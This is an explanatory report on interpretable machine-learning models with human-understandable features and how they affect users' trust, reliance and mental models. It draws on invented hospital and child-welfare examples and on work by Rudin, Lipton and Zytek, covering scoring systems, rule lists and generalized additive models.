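# Interpretable models built on human-understandable features, and their effect on users' trust and mental models

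## What these models are and what they are supposed to do for users

A machine-learning model makes predictions using a rule it has learned from past examples. In many models, the rule consists of millions of numbers that nobody can follow. An interpretable model has a rule that people can read, because it combines familiar information, such as a patient's age, in a way they can trace. Such models attract most interest where a person makes the final decision with the model's help, for instance in medicine, lending or criminal justice. Seeing how the model reached a prediction is meant to help that person judge when to follow it, when to overrule it, and when the model itself needs fixing.

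Take an invented case. A hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within 30 days of going home, so that a discharge nurse can arrange home visits for those at high risk. The model starts every patient at a risk of 4 percent and adds to it according to four facts. For a 70-year-old who lives alone, the sum looks like this:

| Feature | What the model adds | This patient | Contribution |
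|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4 points for everyone | – | 4 |
| Age | 1 point for every five years over 50 | 70 | 4 |
| Hospital admissions in the past year | 6 points each | 2 | 12 |
| Lives alone | 5 points if yes | yes | 5 |
| Blood oxygen at discharge | 8 points if below 92 percent | 95 percent | 0 |

The total is a risk of 25 percent. The hospital offers a visit at 20 percent or more, so this patient gets one.

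Each of the four facts is a feature, meaning a piece of information that a model takes as input or computes on the way to its prediction. These features are human-understandable because the nurse can read them, relate them to something in the world and reason about them. A statistical combination of forty laboratory results might predict readmission just as well, but it would mean nothing to her. When the input is the pixels of a photograph or the characters of a text, the model must first detect concepts, which are features a person would recognise, such as a bird's striped chest.

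The nurse can do the whole sum on paper, so the score is an intrinsically interpretable model. She can read the model's own calculation and needs no second model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what helps people differs between fields. She writes that the designer of an interpretable model has usually constrained its form. The hospital's designer, for example, allowed only four features and combined them only by addition.

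The opposite of an interpretable model is a black box. Rudin uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as most large neural networks are, and for one that its owner keeps secret. The four-feature score would be a black box to the nurse if a vendor sold it without the table.

Suppose the hospital replaces the score with a neural network that reads several hundred entries in the patient's record. The nurse now sees "25 percent" and nothing else. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that prediction which a separate method produces afterwards. The best-known method is probably LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the one case, each with some of its components removed, and runs the black box on all of them. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and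 then fits a short weighted sum that imitates the black box's answers in that neighbourhood. Formally, it looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the black box, x is the case, G is a family of simple models and g is a candidate explanation from it. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, with π_x setting what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of features that g uses. The nurse might read that two recent admissions and living alone pushed the risk up while normal oxygen pulled it down.

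That list looks much like the table above, but it describes a second, simpler model fitted around one patient. This second model can even use different inputs from the black box. For example, Ribeiro and his co-authors explain text classifiers by the presence or absence of words, although the classifier itself may work on long strings of numbers that stand for words. Rudin argues for building readable models instead, partly because of this difference between the explanation and the calculation.

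### What a user can know about a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives "readable" a stricter meaning than "short and in English", using terms that many later papers have adopted. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each part, including every input and weight, makes sense by itself. Both properties depend on the model's size and features as well as its type. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs, for example, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies this idea by capping the depth of its decision trees so that a person can take in the whole tree.

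Lipton treats simulatability as a property of the model. From here on, this report uses the word to mean how well a person can work out what the model will predict for a given input, which has to be tested with people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe such a test, which they call forward simulation. A participant gets an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.

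A user who can work out a model's output by hand has part of a good mental model. A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about how a system works and when it errs. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good one lets the user interpret and predict what the system does and also understand its limits. A user can have the first ability without the second. Suppose a nurse can use a scoring table to compute the score for any patient on the ward correctly. The hospital had almost no young dialysis patients in its past data, so the score runs far too low for them. She may not know this, and the table doesn't show it. To find where the model goes wrong, she has to compare its calculation with something she knows from elsewhere, and being able to read the calculation only gives her the chance to do so.

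### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. In a much-cited definition, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, or what the user does with the prediction. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) apply this distinction to measurement in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI). Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they ask about it, usually with a questionnaire whose answers they combine into a score. They can measure reliance on a yes-or-no prediction by counting how often the user goes along with it. For a numerical prediction, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves from their first estimate towards the model's, as a share of the distance between the two.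 If the nurse first guesses 10 percent, sees the model's estimate of 25 percent and settles on 19 percent, she has moved 9 of the 15 points, a weight of 0.6.

The two measures, questionnaire answers and booking records, can disagree. For example, a nurse named Anna might rate the model 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire but seldom change a decision because of its score, since she has twenty years' experience and a quiet ward, and decides on home visits after talking to the patient. Her colleague Ben might rate it 2 out of 7 but book a visit whenever the score is 20 or more, because he has forty discharges to finish before his shift ends. A researcher with only the questionnaire would expect Anna to follow the model and Ben to ignore it, but with only the booking records would conclude that Ben is the one who trusts it. Scharowski and his co-authors warn against both inferences, and they list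 workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task among the other factors that affect whether people rely on a system. Ben's case is known as "reliance without trust", which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) takes as evidence that trust and reliance are separate constructs.

Some studies do not distinguish trust from reliance. Scharowski and colleagues cite one experiment that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's recommendation, and another that measured it with a survey scale. Both papers report on "trust", but their findings are not directly comparable because they measured different things.

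Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that users can trust a model only if they have something to lose and know it. In their example, a loan officer uses a credit score that the officer knows could be wrong, and a wrong score may mean a default. This condition is easy to overlook in a laboratory. A volunteer who clicks through invented loan applications for a fixed fee runs no such risk, so a questionnaire seems unlikely to measure the same attitude in the volunteer as in the loan officer.

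Ribeiro and his co-authors distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once an organisation deploys it. The hospital's managers decide whether to trust the model when they choose whether to install it, while the nurse decides whether to trust individual predictions forty times a day. She can trust the score in general and still reject its 25 percent estimate for a particular patient. Perhaps one of the patient's two admissions was for a planned cataract operation, which she doesn't consider a warning sign. Without that admission the sum is 19, and the patient falls below the threshold for a visit.

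What the nurse should be aiming for is appropriate reliance: following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. This is harder to observe than it sounds. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and Ben accepts everything, he will be right 90 percent of the time too, without having told a good prediction from a bad one. And when a nurse agrees with a correct score, she may simply have reached the same view beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and find that 20 of them ask for the person's own answer first, then show the model's and allow a revision. Cases where the two disagree at the start are the informative ones. (Risk scores add a complication of their own,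 since a 25 percent risk is neither right nor wrong for a single patient; only the decision to visit can turn out well or badly, or the percentages can prove accurate over many patients.)

Some researchers treat more trust as the goal. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, include it in their definition of interpretability because clinicians don't benefit from a model they understand but don't use. That is a fair point about adoption, but measuring success by trust would reward a bad model that happened to be convincing. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that simply lowering trust doesn't solve this, because people would then also ignore good predictions. According to the paper, people should stop relying on a model if, and only if, relying on it would be wrong.

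Jacovi and colleagues make the aim more precise with a thought experiment about a yes-or-no model that is right half the time, which most people would say nobody should trust. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about the rest, a user can trust it within that group, even though its overall accuracy is the same. On this view, trust in a model's correctness consists in having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its errors, and has little to do with its average performance.

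### The chain of assumptions

The case for models built on human-understandable features assumes that these features make a model readable, that a readable model gives users an accurate mental model, and that an accurate mental model leads them to rely on predictions appropriately and make useful corrections. Individual works tend to cover only some of these steps. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, for example, is a review that covers the later ones. It holds that instructions, explanations and experience shape the user's mental model, which in turn determines performance and shapes trust and reliance.

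Every link is a separate claim about the world, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Understandable features seem, almost by definition, to make a model easier to understand. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) state in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are only as interpretable as their features, so even a plain regression becomes unreadable when its inputs are. But good features are not sufficient, since no nurse could follow the hospital score if it summed 400 well-worded features instead of four. Even a short sum can mislead, because the weight on one feature depends on which others the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Interpretability also depends on the reader, since what a developer finds clear may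 be opaque to a social worker or to a person whose loan the bank has refused.

People who use a readable model do not necessarily form an accurate mental model of it. They may not read what it shows, or they may infer something it doesn't show. A nurse who sees five points for living alone might conclude that moving in with a daughter would lower a patient's risk by five points, when the score reflects only that people who live alone came back more often. Lahav and his co-authors complained in 2018 that researchers took the readability of linear models and decision trees for granted and had not tested it on users. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly complained that the field's standards of evidence amounted to "you'll know it when you see it".

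An accurate mental model of a system does not guarantee that a user will rely on the system appropriately. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) summarises earlier research in which wrong or incomplete expectations led to over-reliance in some cases and unwarranted scepticism in others. This is a reason to want users to have accurate expectations, but they may not act on them. Checking a prediction takes effort, and a user may not have time. People also look less closely at a system's reasoning when they like its conclusion, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

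Correcting a model also takes judgement. Corrections matter because the quantity a model predicts is rarely all that its owners care about. The hospital's data might count a patient who was readmitted somewhere else as a success, and measuring accuracy on those data would not reveal the mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from gaps like this, where the problem as written leaves out part of the goal. A nurse who can read the score may spot such a gap. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as a wound that has started to look infected, and allow for it. But she might just as easily delete the points for living alone because she thinks they are unfair to widows, and the score would then miss patients who needed a visit.

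A user might instead learn when to rely on a model from its track record, without seeing how it works, as most people do with weather forecasts. Lipton argues that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. But he adds that users may also care about which cases a model gets right. If it fails on patients whom the nurse would have judged correctly, her supervision is worth keeping. A fair test of a readable model therefore compares it with a black box of similar accuracy and with the person working alone.

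In practice, a team first chooses the features and words them for their intended users, then builds the model. For tables of data, this is often a generalized additive model, which adds up one separately learned curve per feature. For images and text, it may be a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then derives the label from those concepts alone. Researchers can then measure what users understand of the model, and after that whether users follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong, as experiments on apartment prices set out to do. Researchers also need to measure separately how the displayed features affect trust, for the reasons Anna and Ben illustrate. The last step is to let users adjust the model and see whether their changes improve it.

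## Choosing and wording features that users can reason with

A team building a readable model has to decide which facts to include and what to call them. Zytek and colleagues argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features, based on their work with experts in five fields. They report that confusion about features was a major obstacle in every field. They also searched 19 leading journals and conferences for papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features, and found 106. Only 30 defined the term, and only one measured the interpretability of its features with users, by asking 35 people to calculate each feature's value from its formula.

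### A risk score for child-welfare screeners

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed of the five cases, describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports of possible child abuse in a Colorado county. When a teacher reports a bruise, a team of screeners usually spends five to ten minutes on the case, then either sends it for investigation or records it and takes no further action. A child stays in danger if the team misses real abuse, but a needless investigation can distress a family for years.

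The county was introducing a lasso regression, which is a weighted sum fitted with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Its 461 features included the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and past court involvement. The model estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, and the screeners saw this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. By common standards the model was readable, because it only added up weighted features that people had selected and described in ordinary English.

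In a rehearsal on old cases, three teams of screeners received the score without any explanation. They tended to disregard it when it contradicted their own view, and one team said it did not understand the score's meaning well enough to use it. The researchers then built a display called Sibyl, whose main page listed how far each feature had raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners tried it on case descriptions from real referrals, paired with artificial data to protect privacy. They marked the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8 percent of their 73 case analyses.

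They also found much of it confusing. The display gave yes-or-no features as statements marked true or false, so a screener might read "role of child is sibling: FALSE" and have to turn the sentence round before thinking about what it meant for the child. Age appeared both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no bands, and a band could have a large effect while the number had none. Some features seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, such as whether the family received food aid. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the score, "which I can't imagine is protective". (Perhaps the county simply knew less about families it had rarely dealt with, but nothing on the screen would have told the screener so.)

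The researchers changed the display but not the model. They showed ten features by default, merged the age bands into one entry and included only true statements, such as "child does not have siblings". They also replaced "positive" and "negative" contributions with the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a positive contribution to this score means higher risk.

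Zytek and colleagues later wrote that most of the confusion and distrust in this project came from the features, not the type of model or explanation. The screeners' comments support this only if "features" includes the choice of facts as well as their wording. Of the 12 answers the researchers classified as reasons for low trust, two mentioned confusing information, three said the model had ignored something important, and three others disagreed with the score. The study also did not compare the old and new wording or measure whether anyone made better decisions.

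### Ten properties of a feature

"Interpretable" is too vague a word for these problems. "Two parents have missing date of birth" is good English, but the screener could not reason with it. Zytek and colleagues therefore divide interpretability into separate properties. Many of the examples below come from their hypothetical model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
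|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words and codes in its name | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | The name is how users would naturally put it | Gender: male | Gender is male: TRUE |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | Humidity | log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour of the car |
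| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea users already have | Participation in a course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | Users can trace its value to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the recording | A "quality" score with no stated source |
| Simulatable | Users can recalculate its value from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
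| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | Colour of the car |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | Colour is blue: 1 | Colour: blue |
| Model-ready | It is in the final form used to train the model | Normalized horsepower | Horsepower, for a model trained on normalized data |

Some properties depend on others. For example, a human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. Here, "simulatable" means that a user can recalculate the feature, but elsewhere in this report simulatability refers to the model's prediction. "Yearly miles travelled" is not simulatable because it could mean a total, an average or a trend.

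Features are often both meaningful and predictive, but some are only one or the other. If the fast cars in the data happened to be red, colour would predict speed, and users would be right to distrust it. The missing birth dates evidently helped the county's model predict removals, although the screener saw no reason why they should. Conversely, experts may insist on a feature that turns out to have no predictive value.

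Developers and theorists mostly need the last three properties, because they want to know how the model works and how to improve it. People who use a model to make decisions, or are affected by one, usually need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. Ethicists who check a model for unfairness may need either kind, depending on their training and what they are checking. Anyone may need the four properties in the middle of the table. For the screeners, Zytek and colleagues recommend features that are meaningful, understandable and human-worded, since screeners already trust their own procedure and mainly want to use the model to find what they have missed. Someone using a model to learn about an unfamiliar field might accept features whose relevance is not yet obvious.

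### What users in four other fields needed

In online education, fewer, broader features worked better for teachers and course designers. The people running a course think in terms of "participation" or "achievement" rather than separate counts of video hours, forum posts and homework attempts. They also needed to know which counts went into each broad feature.

Security analysts needed the raw log records behind their model's alerts. The model looked for malware that generates long lists of web addresses and tries each until it reaches one the attacker has registered. It flagged computers using features such as the number of failed address lookups and the randomness of the addresses. Analysts have to investigate the particular addresses behind an alert, so the relevant log lines were more useful to them than a count.

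Six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience worked with a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. The model summarised hours of measurements in features such as average pulse. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports that the clinicians wanted to see how these summaries related to the original values to spot anomalies in a patient's heart rate. An average can look normal even if the pulse was dangerously high for one hour and low for the next.

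Satellite engineers complained that the display did not distinguish real sensor readings from the estimates the software had used to fill gaps. They asked for a mark on the estimates, because a strange reading matters only if the satellite actually sent it.

These reports come from small collaborations and do not show how much each change helped, but they make it hard to defend a general rule such as "always summarise" or "always show the raw data". The teachers wanted an overall picture of a class, while the analysts and clinicians had to examine one case closely. A developer can find out which of these a user needs by asking what the user will do after reading the feature.

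### Turning a model's record back into plain statements

Zytek and colleagues use the term "interpretable feature space" for the form of the data that users find most natural. Developers normally transform data out of this form. They standardize numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary. They also turn a category into several yes-or-no columns (one-hot encoding) and fill in missing values with estimates (imputation). Reverse transforms undo these steps for display to users, while the model continues to use the transformed data.

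Suppose a caseworker uses an invented model that gives the average child a score of 6. For one particular child, the model receives the values in this table:

| Model's input | This child | Average child | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, standardized | −1.2 | 0 | −3 | +3.6 |
| Earlier referrals, standardized | 1.25 | 0 | 4 | +5.0 |
| Lives with parents | 0 | 0.7 | −2 | +1.4 |
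| Lives with a relative | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Lives with a family friend | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Has siblings | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Caregiver's age, standardized | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between this child's value and the average child's value. SHAP, the method behind Sibyl's list, gives the same figures for a weighted sum if it treats the inputs as independent. The contributions add up to 8.3, so the score is 14.3.

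The developer recovers the original numbers with x = μ + σz, where z is the standardized value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. If children in the data are 8 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 5, this child is 8 + 5 × (−1.2) = 2 years old. If the average number of referrals is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 2, the family has had 1.5 + 2 × 1.25 = 4.

The three columns about the child's home describe one fact, so their contributions have to be added: 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.3. Living with a relative therefore raises the risk slightly compared with the average child, because most children in the data live with their parents, and the model gives that arrangement a lower score. A caseworker who saw only the line for "lives with a relative" would think it lowered the risk by 0.8.

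"Has siblings: 0" becomes "The child has no siblings". The caregiver's age needs more care. Nobody had recorded it, so the software filled in the average, which is 0 after standardizing. Converting that to "The caregiver is 34" would present a guess as a fact. The caseworker should read this instead:

| Statement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The child is 2 years old | +3.6 |
| The family has had 4 earlier referrals | +5.0 |
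| The child lives with a relative | +0.3 |
| The child has no siblings | −0.6 |
| The caregiver's age is not on record | 0 |

The total is still 8.3. The contributions survive the change of units, but the weights do not. A weight of −3 on standardized age means three points less for every five years, or 0.6 points less per year. In general,

w × (x − μ)/σ = (w/σ) × x − wμ/σ

so the developer must divide the weight by the standard deviation and add the constant −wμ/σ to the starting value. For age, −3z becomes 4.8 − 0.6 × age, which again gives 3.6 for a 2-year-old. The weight of 4 on referrals becomes 2 points per referral, with 3 points taken off the starting value. Printing "age: 2 years" beside the old weight of −3 would suggest that each birthday lowers the score by three points. Reversing a yes-or-no feature also changes its weight: "has siblings, +1" is the same as "has no siblings,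 −1" with one point added to the starting value.

Some features are hard to restate simply. If a model uses the natural logarithm of household income with a weight of −2, the display can show income in dollars, but an extra thousand dollars does not change the score by a fixed number of points. The developer can say instead that each doubling of income lowers the score by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 points.

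Writing such conversions by hand for every model is tedious and error-prone. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that automates them. It keeps track of four forms of the data: the original, the one the model needs, the one the explanation method needs and the one users should see. For a house in San Francisco, these might be a latitude and longitude, a yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood, a single neighbourhood column, and "Oceanview (San Francisco)". The software adds up the contributions of one-hot columns, as in the example above. It stops at any step it cannot reverse. For instance, if a developer has combined several measurements into one before training, there may be no way to divide the contribution among them.

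Zytek and colleagues tested the converted explanations with 94 people, who rated the usefulness of charts about house prices and students' results from 1 to 5. Participants with little data experience and no real-estate experience gave the converted charts an average of 3.06 and the model's own format 2.40. One of them asked about a standardized value, "What does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Participants with more data experience but no real-estate experience preferred the model's format, by 3.01 to 2.73. People who had worked in real estate slightly preferred the converted housing charts, by 2.88 to 2.72. Some of them were puzzled by a house with 190 bedrooms, although the instructions had said that each row of the data described a whole block. The conversion had restored the units, but the features still described blocks, which estate agents do not normally think about.

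### What each choice costs

Reverse transforms can improve only how the model's features are presented. The team still has to choose which features the model uses, and each choice involves a tradeoff.

Removing features gives users less to read but may make the model less accurate. The loss seems to have been small in the child-welfare project. Zewe quotes Zytek as saying that the team retrained the model on interpretable features alone and the loss of performance was "almost negligible", though the article gives no figures. Sibyl's designers kept all the features in the model but displayed only the ten with the largest contributions. The displayed contributions therefore don't add up to the score, and the many small ones left out may together outweigh a large one. A last line for "everything else" would make the total add up, but it wouldn't make those small contributions any clearer. Later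 experiments test whether a model with fewer features helps users make decisions.

Adding referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total saves two lines, but the screener can no longer see which kind occurred. A model trained on the total also has to treat all three kinds alike. The developer can avoid this by training on the separate counts and adding up their contributions only in the display. Grouping numbers into bands raises a similar problem. "Subalpine" means more to a forester than "2,525 to 3,192 metres", but under either name, a model trained on the band ignores differences within it, and its predictions may jump at the edge. Developers can also use aggregation to hide things deliberately. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model of reoffending that raises the predicted risk for Black defendants, whose developer hides race inside a feature with the readable name "socioeconomic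 factors".

Food aid, like living alone in the hospital score, may help predict an outcome without causing it. The screeners saw the danger of confusing prediction with causation when they reviewed a Sibyl page that let them change a child's details and see how the score changed. They worried that colleagues would read the changes as advice, and preferred to use the page for reviewing decisions afterwards. Restricting a model to known causes would reduce this risk, but it requires evidence that training data rarely contain. It would also exclude useful warning signs and any pattern that experts have not yet discovered.

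**Features that the user can act on.** A family can't change a child's age or its own history of referrals, so a score built on these facts gives the family nothing it can change. Features such as attendance at medical appointments would be more useful to a caseworker planning support. But a model without age would not account for the vulnerability of infants, which the screeners consider important. People can also change an actionable feature without changing what it stands for, such as by attending appointments but ignoring the advice. The taxonomy leaves causal and actionable features for separate discussion because whether a feature is causal or actionable depends on its meaning, not its form.

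Readable feature names can also reduce privacy. If a file leaks, a column named "mother has a criminal record" reveals far more than one named "x12".

### Asking users, and asking language models

Developers usually judge for themselves whether a feature is understandable. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked users instead, with a questionnaire called the Feature Understandability Scale. People rate each feature on eight or nine five-point items, which cover how well they understand the feature and its measurement and how they think it relates to the outcome. The feature's score is the average of these ratings. In this pilot study, the researchers selected the ten most predictive features and kept the five that people understood best.

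In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting explanations on new participants. They used one dataset about telephone customers who might switch company and another about physical signs of smoking. They ranked the features by repeatedly training a model and removing the least important ones. One version of the final model used the five most informative features, and the other used the five most understandable from a longer list of informative ones, with minimal loss of accuracy. Participants read short texts that justified individual predictions by saying which features were above or below average. When they rated the texts separately, those with understandable features scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they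 compared two texts directly, they chose the one with understandable features significantly more often than chance.

A second study of Pyreal also used direct comparisons, and participants with little machine-learning experience preferred the converted chart in 110 of 120 pairs. Such comparisons detect preferences well, but people at work normally see only one version, so the separate ratings are probably a better guide to how much difference they would notice. Neither study tested whether participants understood the features correctly, and the understandability scale measures only how well people think they understand. Rossberg and her co-authors also used random forests, which combine many decision trees, so their participants read familiar words but still could not follow the model's calculation.

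Developers can now use language models to generate new, already named features with little effort. In CAAFE, an early example, a language model reads a description of a dataset and writes code for new columns, which the system keeps or drops according to their effect on accuracy. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reviews CAAFE and several successors and concludes that domain experts often find the resulting features difficult to interpret or validate. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) says that such methods produce features with clear meanings, but lists hallucinations, hidden bias and unstable performance among their problems. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) adds human preferences to the search for features and reports better predictions than competing methods on 13 datasets, with or without the human feedback. This result leaves open whether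 the people involved found the features any easier to use.

The problem is easiest to see when the features come from text. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) describes a system developed at the advertising company Teads. One language model proposes about 90 features at a time, each with a name, a short list of possible values and a description. A cheaper model reads every text and assigns the values. A conventional classifier then tests the features, and the system shows the first model pairs of cases that the classifier ranked in the wrong order and asks for a feature that would separate them.

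Adding ten of these features improved predictions of which book reviews readers would find helpful, raising the AUC from 0.761 to 0.837. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) Adding two standard numerical representations of the text, which no user could read, raised the AUC further to 0.851. For programming questions, either of those representations alone did better than the ten named features. Using only readable features therefore sacrificed some accuracy. In live advertising, the new features also made predictions 30 to 50 percent slower.

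The feature names vary in clarity. For crowdfunding projects, "target audience", with values such as families or artists, would make sense to almost anyone. But the most influential feature by far was "specificity of core noun", which classifies the main noun in a project's title. A project's founder might not know how to apply that description, or why a vaguer noun should matter. The founder also could not recalculate the value with confidence, because it depends on another language model's judgement. Barlier and Skrlj describe their features as a transparent audit trail for every prediction, but did not test them with users.

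## Building a readable model for tabular data

After choosing its features, a team needs a model that combines them in a way users can follow. The team has the most options with tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature. Rudin's argument for using readable models in high-stakes decisions is strongest for such data.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

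An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a user looking at a single prediction can't tell whether it belongs to the other 10 percent.

An explanation can also reach the right prediction for the wrong reasons. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

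Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves, although many may not know that. They would see the omission if they could read the model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If staff get each item wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a model that needs only three items.

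The COMPAS examples are better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Her point about imperfect explanations applies even to a neural network that anyone can download.

Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data properly. She calls it a myth that a black box necessarily predicts better, which is the usual reason for accepting one. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them before training again.

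Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, which would rarely if ever be possible. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She accepts that readable models take more expert time and can be harder to compute. Companies that charge for each prediction could also lose their profits if anyone could copy the model.

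### Scores, rule lists and trees

A scoring system is a weighted sum with few features and whole-number weights. Rudin's example, produced by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, estimates the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison or jail. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Two more one-point items cover other details of the person's arrest record. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. Scoring systems suit people who have to work out a risk by hand, and doctors have designed hundreds of them.

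A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
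4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS. Rule lists work well when the user needs a yes-or-no answer that depends on combinations of facts. A decision tree is better when different groups of people need different questions, because each answer leads to its own branch. Both produce abrupt changes in predictions. For example, the list's prediction for a man with no prior offences changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday.

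Older algorithms build such models one condition at a time and never reconsider the early choices. Rudin says they may use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least ten of them. There are far too many possible lists to try individually, but CORELS uses mathematical theorems to eliminate large groups of them at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Finding the best whole-number weights for a scoring system is also a hard search problem. Developers can avoid it by rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, but Rudin warns that the results tend to be less accurate.

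### Generalized additive models

If risk changes gradually with a feature, or falls and then rises again, a generalized additive model (GAM) is usually the better choice. It adds up the heights of its curves at the patient's values:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

Here x1 to xp are the features, f1 to fp are their shape functions and b0 is a starting value. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability q that the answer is yes. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions can be added. For a price, g usually leaves the number unchanged. For a probability, g is normally the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value, so no sum can produce a probability below 0 or above 1. Ordinary linear regression is a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line.

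Suppose the hospital in the earlier example replaces its discharge score with a GAM. These invented figures are for the same 70-year-old:

| Term | This patient | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −2.2 |
| Age | 70 | +0.2 |
| Hospital admissions in the past year | 2 | +0.7 |
| Lives alone | yes | +0.3 |
| Blood oxygen at discharge | 95 percent | −0.1 |
| Total | | −1.1 |

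To turn the total into a probability, the software calculates 1/(1 + e^1.1), which is 0.25. The risk is 25 percent.

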